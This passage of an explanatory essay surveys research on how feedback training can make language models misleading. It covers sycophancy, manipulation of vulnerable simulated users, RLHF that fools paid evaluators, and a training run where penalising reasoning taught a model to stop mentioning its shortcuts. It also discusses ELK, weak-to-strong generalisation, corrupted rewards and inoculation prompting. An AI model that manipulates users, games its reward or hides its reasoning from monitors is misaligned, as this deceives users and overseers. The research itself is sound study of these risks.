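λ = τ · ln(M₁ / M₀)

or zero if M₁ is no larger than M₀. In the example with a one-point lead, λ is 1 and the rate of agreement stays at 20 per cent. The penalty removes only the increase due to training, so the chatbot still agrees with false beliefs as often as its starting version did.

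To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which beliefs are false and detect when an answer agrees with them. Agreement can be hard to recognise, for instance when an answer leaves out the facts that count against the user's view. If the detector misses such answers, training may make them more common. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

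### Users who are easier to win over

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise within days, but a chatbot that misled only a few people would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained on approval from simulated users in situations based on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when doing so earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

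Suppose 60 per cent of all users approve of an honest reply. A manipulative reply wins approval from 95 per cent of vulnerable users but only 10 per cent of the others. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, the average approval rates are:

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Manipulates everyone | 11.7% |
| Is honest with everyone | 60.0% |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 60.7% |

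The flip rate here depends on the user and is highest for vulnerable users, whom the chatbot can learn to recognise. It then gets a slightly higher reward for manipulating them than for being honest with them. If it couldn't tell users apart, it would get the highest reward by being honest with everyone.

Ordinary checks would probably miss this. A gain of 0.7 points in average approval looks like a small improvement. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and may not recognise manipulation when it does appear. Checking conversations with people who seem vulnerable would work better, but the developer would first have to know what kinds of vulnerability to look for.

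Williams and Carroll's users were simulated, so we can't infer from the experiment how many real users are vulnerable in this way or how quickly a commercial chatbot would find them. But it does show that a developer can't rely on honest feedback from most users to keep a chatbot honest with all of them.

### Answers that mislead paid evaluators

Paid chatbot raters can at least be given instructions and paid for accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could also make a model better at misleading such raters. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, and other researchers have often cited it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

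The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, from a dataset called QuALITY, a model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, from a dataset called APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

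Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The first is whether the answer is really correct, which is Y* in the notation used for the factories. The second is the judgment of a human evaluator with limited time, which is Y. The third is an automatic substitute for that judgment, such as a reward model. They tried three versions of this substitute:

- **Task-specific.** A reward model for the reading task, based on people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier study.
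- **General.** A reward model for the reading task, based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and choose between two models' answers.
- **Simple tests.** A reward for programs that passed the two easiest tests for a problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had usually judged programs by writing a few simple tests, about 2.4 on average.

The reading model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the programming model was a DeepSeek model of the same size. Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

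Thirty-five people recruited through the freelance site Upwork judged answers in the reading task. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run on tests they wrote. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

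The evaluators were paid more for accurate judgments, unlike Gujarat's auditors, who risked losing customers by telling the truth. On the reading task, a judgment earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong. On the programming task, a judgment made with full confidence earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

RLHF barely improved the models' real performance, but it made evaluators approve of their answers more often. The false approvals in the table are the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

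| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing, with an error rate of 58.5 per cent. If about half of the model's answers were correct, the two flip rates added up to about 1.17, above the usual limit of one. An answer the evaluators rejected was then more likely to be right than one they approved.

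The change also makes it harder to use a trusted sample. A developer who estimated the rate of false approvals before training would have corrected the later labels using 41 per cent, when the right figure was 65 per cent. Each new version of the model would need its own trusted sample.

Between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result isn't due to a few gullible evaluators. They didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

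Training made the models' wrong answers harder to recognise. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied more on tests. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests.

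Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF, although a similar one had caught a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. A detector that works on models built to deceive may therefore fail on models that become misleading during training.

### The missing story

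When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that faults in the substitute reward caused the problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had intended to build on the experiment, but when they examined its code, they found that those faults were larger than Wen and colleagues had disclosed (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

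The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could not check an argument against the text, so they could reward it only for sounding plausible.

The model in training didn't have enough of the story either, because the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86 to 88 per cent of them as insufficient. GPT-4o was a reasonable choice for this check because it had answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly from the full passages.

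The model therefore had to guess most of the answers, and training could improve only its arguments. In Chandna and colleagues' reruns of the original experiment, it learned to give the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The task required it to choose an answer and defend it, even though the honest response would have been that it didn't have enough information.

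Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original experiment. The reward increased in both experiments.

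Chandna and colleagues also ran a version that kept the new model and the other improvements but again removed most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the large gain depended on the story. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the original faults were back. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but this test suggests that the older model or the original format also contributed. They didn't test those two changes separately.

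Wen and colleagues replied that both choices were realistic. Popular training software often cuts long texts, and many companies can't afford the computing power to avoid it, even if the largest laboratories can. They left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Earlier research on supervising AI had also kept the text from judges. They stand by the claim that the models became misleading without anyone intending it, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

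The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. People often judge answers without checking the source, but that doesn't explain why the model in training should have to answer questions about a story it hasn't read. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier research had other information to help assess an argument, and that the paper never mentioned withholding the story.

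In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would be better or worse at judging the repaired model. They also did not rerun the task-specific version, which produced the rise from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, even though its reward model lacked the story too. A single run with the full stories took eight powerful processors about three days, and their budget was limited.

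They also did not retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged it to write dense code that people found hard to read. These faults are less severe than those in the reading task. The programming result is probably the strongest part of the original study, since they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

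The human study is still evidence that a model trained without regard to the truth can become better at convincing people. The evaluators had the complete passage, though three minutes was too short to read it all, and they still accepted more wrong answers. The study is much weaker evidence that RLHF has this effect when a developer gives the model and the reward model the information they need.

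### Paid evaluators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They say user feedback has led to this in real products, but they have doubts about whether feedback from paid annotators does the same. A developer can tell annotators what counts as a good answer, give them time to check it, and test them on questions with known answers. Users can rate answers however they like, and may be rating advice about their own relationships or beliefs.

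Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason users' feedback might be worse. Evaluators may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. If someone asks a question based on a misconception and then rates the replies, the rater always shares the misconception, whereas an independent annotator may not. They therefore expect RLHF to produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

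Paying annotators doesn't remove every bias from their choices. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and others, which found that people tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. An annotator who doesn't share the belief might still choose such an answer because it seems kinder.

Developers can also mix feedback from users and paid annotators. Wen and colleagues took their general reward from Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own prompts, and used it to train a model to answer reading questions. Paid evaluators then judged the answers, so this was only partly an experiment on annotator feedback.

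The evidence still supports the claim that training on approval can make a chatbot more misleading when the people or programs judging it can't recognise a good answer or don't reward one. GPT-4o is a real example involving users, and Williams and Carroll's simulation suggests how much worse the problem could get. Wen and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that the same thing usually happens with well-informed annotators. The repaired version is a counterexample for one task, but it was an easy case in one respect, because the reward model could look up the answer in the text.

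### Penalising what a model writes down

Developers need records of a model's behaviour as well as ratings of its answers. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a test without solving the problem. The text is useful only as long as training doesn't reward the model for omitting those signs.

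*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The penalty seems to have taught the model mainly to stop mentioning shortcuts, rather than to take fewer of them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. A developer who counted only the words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown.

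A comparison run supports the view that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. When the reasoning was hidden from the system that applied the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. However, the training was small-scale and the run was not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It can still penalise shortcuts it detects in the finished work. That check will miss some shortcuts, but the reasoning remains a separate source of evidence about them. If the developer also penalises the reasoning, the model can learn to hide shortcuts from both checks, much as a teacher who knew Jacob and Levitt's tests could alter answers without triggering them.

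Leaving a model's reasoning alone during training may not be enough if the model can already control what it writes there. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had more of this control than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that measures this control didn't exist yet.

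## Whether a capable model learns the truth or the evaluator's errors

A developer who can't rely on a model's written reasoning could train the model to answer questions about what it knows. But somebody has to grade those answers during training, and the model may know things the grader doesn't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report such knowledge honestly. Researchers now call this problem ELK, after the paper's title.

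### Two reporters with the same score

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with equipment operated by an AI system. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system carries out the plans they are likely to approve.

Some plans produce footage that looks fine even though the diamond is gone. A thief might replace it with a fake, or somebody might tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, so its calculations must contain information about the tampering that people can't get from the footage alone.

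The developer could therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can grade its answers in simple scenes, where they can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce: a direct translator, which uses the predictor's calculations to work out where the diamond is, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and is therefore an evaluation simulator.

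| Scene | Is the diamond there? | What a viewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: obvious tampering | No | No | No | No |
| Later: skilled tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters get full marks in training. If the people grading them make any mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats those mistakes. Adding scenes with skilled tampering to the training data would therefore backfire if the tampering fooled the graders.

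Christiano and colleagues agree that extra cameras would be sensible. But a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every camera, and the researchers would rather not have an AI searching for such plans at all. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they test each proposal by trying to invent a situation where it fails.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so a developer might reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state like a random number, to choose among the explanations a person would find consistent with the footage. Its answers would then change with the state without being more honest.

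### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem in mathematical form. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Here is a diagram of this kind for a model that answers questions about whether factories break the pollution limit:

```
              +-->  D  (model's answer)  -------+
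              |                                 v
  Y  -->  X --+                                 U  (reward)
              |                                 ^
              +-->  E  (evaluator's verdict)  --+
```

Y is whether the plant really breaks the limit, and X is the data that both the model and the evaluator see. The reward U is 1 if the model's answer D matches the evaluator's verdict E, and 0 otherwise. Y can affect U only through X. If the evaluator could measure the pollution directly, there would also be an arrow from Y to E.

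Four definitions are needed:

- An answer is **honest** if it is the one the model considers most likely to be true. It can still be false, like the decision of a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman.
- A model is **robustly capable** over a set of circumstances if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them.
- The evaluator makes **learnable mistakes** if there are cases where, given everything the model sees, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth.
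- An **evaluation simulator** always gives the evaluator's most likely verdict.

Suppose a model can tell from the data that 200 coal-burning plants are over the limit, but the evaluator wrongly clears 160 of them. An honest model is rewarded for only 40 of these plants, while a model that calls them all compliant is rewarded for 160. If the evaluator cleared 80 of the 200, and the model couldn't tell which, the honest model would be rewarded for 120 and the dishonest one for 80. Training can therefore teach a model the evaluator's mistakes when the evaluator is wrong more than half the time about a kind of case the model can recognise. The majority vote on the inspectors' records also failed once the error rate passed one half.

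The first theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest. The reward depends only on matching the evaluator, so the best answer is always the evaluator's most likely verdict, which differs from the most likely truth in the cases with learnable mistakes. A capable model has also learned the most likely truth, because an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that, under certain conditions, a model that does well however its environment changes must have learned an accurate picture of how that environment works. When the verdict and the truth differ, the model therefore gives an answer that is false according to what it has learned.

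The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A model that aims to give the answer most likely to be true will give the same answers in training as one that aims to give the answer the evaluator would accept, so both earn the maximum reward. If the training method does not favour one maximum-reward model over another, it may produce the second kind, which will repeat the evaluator's mistakes when it reaches cases where the evaluator makes them. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the model is still capable but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

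They also have a more encouraging result. If the evaluator is always right, honest answers earn the most reward, even for a model that doesn't know everything.

### How far the theorems reach

The first theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because its formal version covers only the circumstances in which the model was trained. A model that lies about coal plants and is honest about everything else could also earn the highest reward in training, and might answer honestly when asked about something new. A model would have to be an evaluation simulator everywhere only if it earned the highest possible training reward everywhere.

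The assumption of optimal behaviour is also unrealistic for current models. If coal plants make up 200 of a million training examples, a model loses very little reward by being honest about them, and training may end before it has learned the exception. The evaluators' mistakes may be too complicated for the model to learn. But these limits offer less protection against learning the errors as models become more capable, and the theorem was meant for very capable models.

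The formal proof also assumes that the evaluator decides on the right answer without reading the model's. Real evaluators read the model's answer and may find it persuasive, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment did. Dropping this assumption probably doesn't help honesty, since the model could then also benefit from a false answer by persuading the evaluator.

The second theorem shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, not that it is likely. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network in many small steps and reaches some solutions more easily than others that score equally well. Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. A human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions. A direct translator needs a way to turn the predictor's concepts into human ones, which might be harder if the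 predictor represents the vault as millions of coordinates and people ask about "the diamond". Friedl and colleagues leave out this difficulty by assuming that the model and the developers use the same variables to represent the world.

The definition of a method without preferences refers to what the developers know, so the theorem is best read as a limit on what developers can be sure of when they can observe only a model's answers. They might do better if they could also examine its internal calculations, but they would need a way to tell a record of the truth from a record of what people would believe.

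### Students that outdo their teachers

Experiments give some reason for optimism. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a weak language model label data and then trained a much stronger model on the labels. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The strong model often did better than the weak one, although it was trained to copy the weak model's labels.

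The usual measure of success is

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

where "accuracy with true labels" is what the same student achieves when trained on correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that starts with 60 per cent accuracy, learns from a teacher with 70 per cent, and ends up with 75. If true labels would have brought it to 90 per cent, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, or 0.25.

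In Burns and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training left the student model far short of its full ability. They got better results by also rewarding it for being confident, even when it disagreed with its teacher. According to OpenAI's summary, *weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

The patterns a student can represent partly determine which of its teacher's errors it copies, as Li and Cai showed for linear students. Great Models Think Alike adds that the student may know things the teacher doesn't. If a teacher mislabels sarcastic film reviews, a student that already understands sarcasm may treat those labels as exceptions to a rule that fits the other reviews.

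Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, connect this to evidence that neural networks learn simple functions first. If the truth is simpler for the student than the teacher's mistakes are, the student may learn the truth and ignore many of the mistakes. In support, they cite Burns and colleagues, who found that extra training on unlabeled text related to the task helped the student recover more of the gap, possibly because it made the relevant concepts easier to use.

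By the same reasoning, a student will copy mistakes that are simple and common. Harris and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. "Agree with the user" is an easy rule to learn, and it predicts many of a flattered evaluator's judgments. Self-interest often produces simple errors too, such as "clear the plants that pay". A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text by people with ordinary biases, so it may find those biases easier to predict than the odd mistakes of a small model. If so, experiments that use small models as teachers make human supervision look safer than it is.

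How long the student trains also matters. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a simple image-recognition network that learns from a weaker one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long can undo some of the improvement. A developer without correct labels would have trouble knowing when to stop.

Stopping early can't be the whole explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists it with two other common explanations, that the student can represent more than the teacher and that the student's training penalises complicated rules more heavily than the teacher's does. It then studies a student with none of these advantages, which has the same form as its teacher and trains until it fits the labels completely. How much this student improves can depend on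 how many new examples the teacher labels.

These results don't contradict Friedl and colleagues' first theorem. The student outperforms its teacher when the teacher's mistakes aren't learnable, or when the student hasn't finished learning them. Neither condition gives much protection when a very capable model is trained on labels with a simple, consistent bias.

### Weak-to-strong training in 2026

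Progress since 2023 has been uneven. *Trust Functions* (2026), an attempt to learn when to trust a weak teacher, describes a persistent performance gap between students trained by weak teachers and models trained on correct labels. It also cites evidence that confident wrong labels do much more damage when the student later faces cases unlike those it was trained on.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. A student model with 4 billion parameters, trained with a teacher of 0.5 billion, had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

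One of the agents' methods is a more flexible version of the flip-rate corrections used for hiring labels. It estimates how often the teacher's label is wrong on each kind of case, using clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student's prediction changes when the question is reworded. It then combines the teacher's label with the student's prediction, retrains the student and repeats the estimate. This recovered 0.78 of the gap, but the method will not correct a bias that the student shares with the teacher from the start.

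Another method, which recovered 0.93, uses no labels when searching the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. The search doesn't show which side of the pattern is "true", so the agents chose the side that matched most of the weak teacher's labels. The method therefore still needed the teacher to be right more often than wrong.

The figure of 0.97 also depended on information that a developer might not have. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against those labels, so they could find out which ideas worked. Nobody could run such a server for questions that people can't answer. The agents also found shortcuts, such as trying many random seeds and keeping the best.

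Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. On a full-size model, Claude Sonnet 4, the flip-rate method gained 0.5 points, which could be chance. The model's own opinions about the answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they asked for those opinions too crudely, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

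### Rewards seen from only one place

Developers could also change where the feedback comes from. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose rewards may be false. They give every state a true reward and an observed reward, with a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

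If the corruption has no limits, an agent cannot reliably learn the true rewards. Any world with rewards from 0 to 1 has a mirror image in which each true reward r is replaced with 1 − r. For example, if baking cakes is valuable and standing in the shower is worthless in one world, the reverse is true in the other. Some corruption function always makes the observed rewards the same in both worlds, so an agent behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards from the two worlds then add up to exactly 1 per step, which means that the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

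An agent's regret is the true reward it loses by not following the best policy for its world. Everitt and colleagues prove that, because of these mirror images, no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half the highest possible value. An agent that acts at random may do about as well by this standard.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 100 states, most of them with a decent true reward, and only two can be corrupt. In the worst case, an agent that pursues the observed reward still loses 0.99 points per step, and so does one designed to allow for the corruption. Repeated visits to the state that looks best don't help, because the observed reward there always comes from the same faulty sensor.

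The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about one state while it is in another. Suppose a robot's true reward is either 0 or 1 in each of two rooms, and at most one room distorts what it perceives. It sees a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower.

| What the robot can see | Observations | True rewards that remain possible (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the room it is in | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | 0 and 1, or 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 |
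| Both rooms from either one | Kitchen 0 and shower 1, both times | 0 and 1 |

In the second row, any other answer would mean that both rooms had distorted the robot's perception. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can use a majority vote to learn the true reward of any state it can observe from more than 2q states. One observation is enough if it comes from a state known to be safe.

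Such feedback might come from a person who reviews a recording of the shower and gives the robot a verdict once it is back in the laboratory. Gujarat's back-checks were similar in that the people who took the second readings didn't depend on the plant for business. The SmartVault's developer would need evidence about the diamond from a source the AI's plans couldn't affect.

The guarantee covers faults that depend on where the agent is, such as a short circuit, but not a supervisor who is mistaken about the shower wherever the robot is. Everitt and colleagues point out that if all the observations are wrong in a consistent way, the agent can't distinguish this from a world with no corruption.

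When there is no second viewpoint, one proposal is to make the agent search less hard for the highest reward. Suppose 100 states show a high reward and five of them are corrupt. An agent that seeks the maximum may well end up in one of the five, because a broken sensor can show a perfect score. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding them. This helps only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and the agent gives up some reward.

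### Training on the flaw under its own name

Another approach keeps the flawed data but tells the model what is wrong with it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) use training examples that show an unwanted behaviour, such as programs that pass the one test shown and fail on everything else. They add an instruction asking for exactly this behaviour to each training prompt, then leave it out when the model is in use.

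Their explanation is that without the instruction, the model learns to cheat when someone asks for a program, whereas with it, the model learns to cheat when asked to cheat, which it may already do. The researchers therefore test instructions before training and choose the one that most reliably produces the bad behaviour.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the bad behaviour is still in the model after inoculation. Training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Inoculated models rarely did this by default, but telling the model that it was evil brought the behaviour back fairly easily. Instructions about writing code also brought some of it back, including an instruction to write *secure* code.

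Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite one study in which inoculation gave only partial protection against models that exploit flaws in their rewards, and another that attributes part of the benefit to training under any fixed prompt, whatever the prompt means.

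Their own method replaces the instruction with a new "word" that users can't type. They teach the model what the word means, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behaviour, then remove the word before the model goes into use. For a Qwen model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the ordinary English instruction made 32 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 0.1 per cent with the new word.

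The method failed on sycophancy. After training on examples that endorsed users' answers, the Qwen model agreed with wrong answers 29.8 per cent of the time. An English instruction, with some clean examples mixed in, reduced this to 17.7 per cent, but the new word reduced it only to 27.4 per cent. For a second model, OLMo, even the English instruction made almost no difference.

### Describing the evaluator

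In Harris and colleagues' method, evaluation-conditioned training, each training example comes with a note about who is judging it and how reliable they are, rather than a description of the bad behaviour. When the model is used, it gets a note describing a better evaluator than any in training. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the model still simulates an evaluator, but the note is meant to make it simulate a good one.

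In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political articles written from four points of view: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. They trained one version with the correct label on each article, one with no labels, and one with shuffled labels that usually didn't match. They then gave the correctly labelled version a label not used in its training, "UNBIASED", and tested it on 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposite sides.

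The second experiment used one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had to judge it. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| The user's answer is | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label given to the model included the value of s. In the test, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility.

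| | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels | Before this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Refusals to political requests | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Agreement with wrong sums | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |
| Accuracy on sums | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% | 52.6% |

Correct labels helped in both experiments, and the comparison with shuffled labels shows that the benefit didn't come from the extra text alone. In the political experiment, training on the biased articles had made a fairly even-handed model less so, and the labels undid a little under half of the damage. A developer with only those articles would have got a more even-handed model by not training on them. The method is useful only when flawed data also contain something the developer wants the model to learn. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, was closely related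 to the model that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

Training in the sums experiment improved the starting model, but not reliably. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to use the label, while in the other three it remained as sycophantic as before. The average of 21.6 per cent has a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so it describes few of the runs well.

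The training data in both experiments contained more help than a developer could count on. When s was below 1, honesty about a wrong sum earned more than agreement. If s was equally likely to have any value in its range, this was true of half the training cases, and the labels showed which half. The political articles included bias in both directions, so "unbiased" fell between views the model had already seen. Neither experiment tested evaluators who all make the same mistake to a similar degree. The model could also do one-digit addition easily, so the method only had to bring out knowledge the model clearly had.

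### When nobody can describe the flaw

In these experiments, the researchers created the flaw and could describe it exactly. Developers often can't describe a flaw that precisely, as with GPT-4o's sycophancy. The results with shuffled labels suggest that a wrong description may be no better than none. Inoculation against one unwanted behavior also does nothing to stop the model from learning another that nobody has noticed.

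Africa and Holmes's new word avoids part of the problem, because people only need to recognise the bad behaviour, not describe it. Testers who could pick out the answers that felt wrong could supply the pairs. But they would have to pick out about a thousand such answers, and the method didn't work on sycophancy, the flaw that GPT-4o's testers failed to name.

A developer could also try a very general label, such as "an evaluator who makes no mistakes". The model might take this to mean the truth, or whatever people imagine such an evaluator would approve. The two readings differ only where people are wrong without realising it. Since the label never appears in training, the training data can't show which reading the model has learned. This is the same choice as the one between the direct translator and the human simulator, and Friedl and colleagues' second theorem applies here too.

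Facts about who made a record may be more useful than a guess at its flaws. In Gujarat, auditors who were randomly assigned and centrally paid hid far fewer violations than auditors whom the plants chose and paid. If each report were labelled with how its auditor was assigned and paid, a model trained on both kinds of report could learn how these terms affect the readings before anyone had worked out what the auditors were doing. Asked to answer as a centrally paid auditor would, the model should repeat far fewer of the false reports, though it would keep any errors that both kinds of auditor made. Harris and colleagues didn't test labels of this sort. The labels would be useless if every auditor had worked for the plants, because all the reports would then carry the same one.
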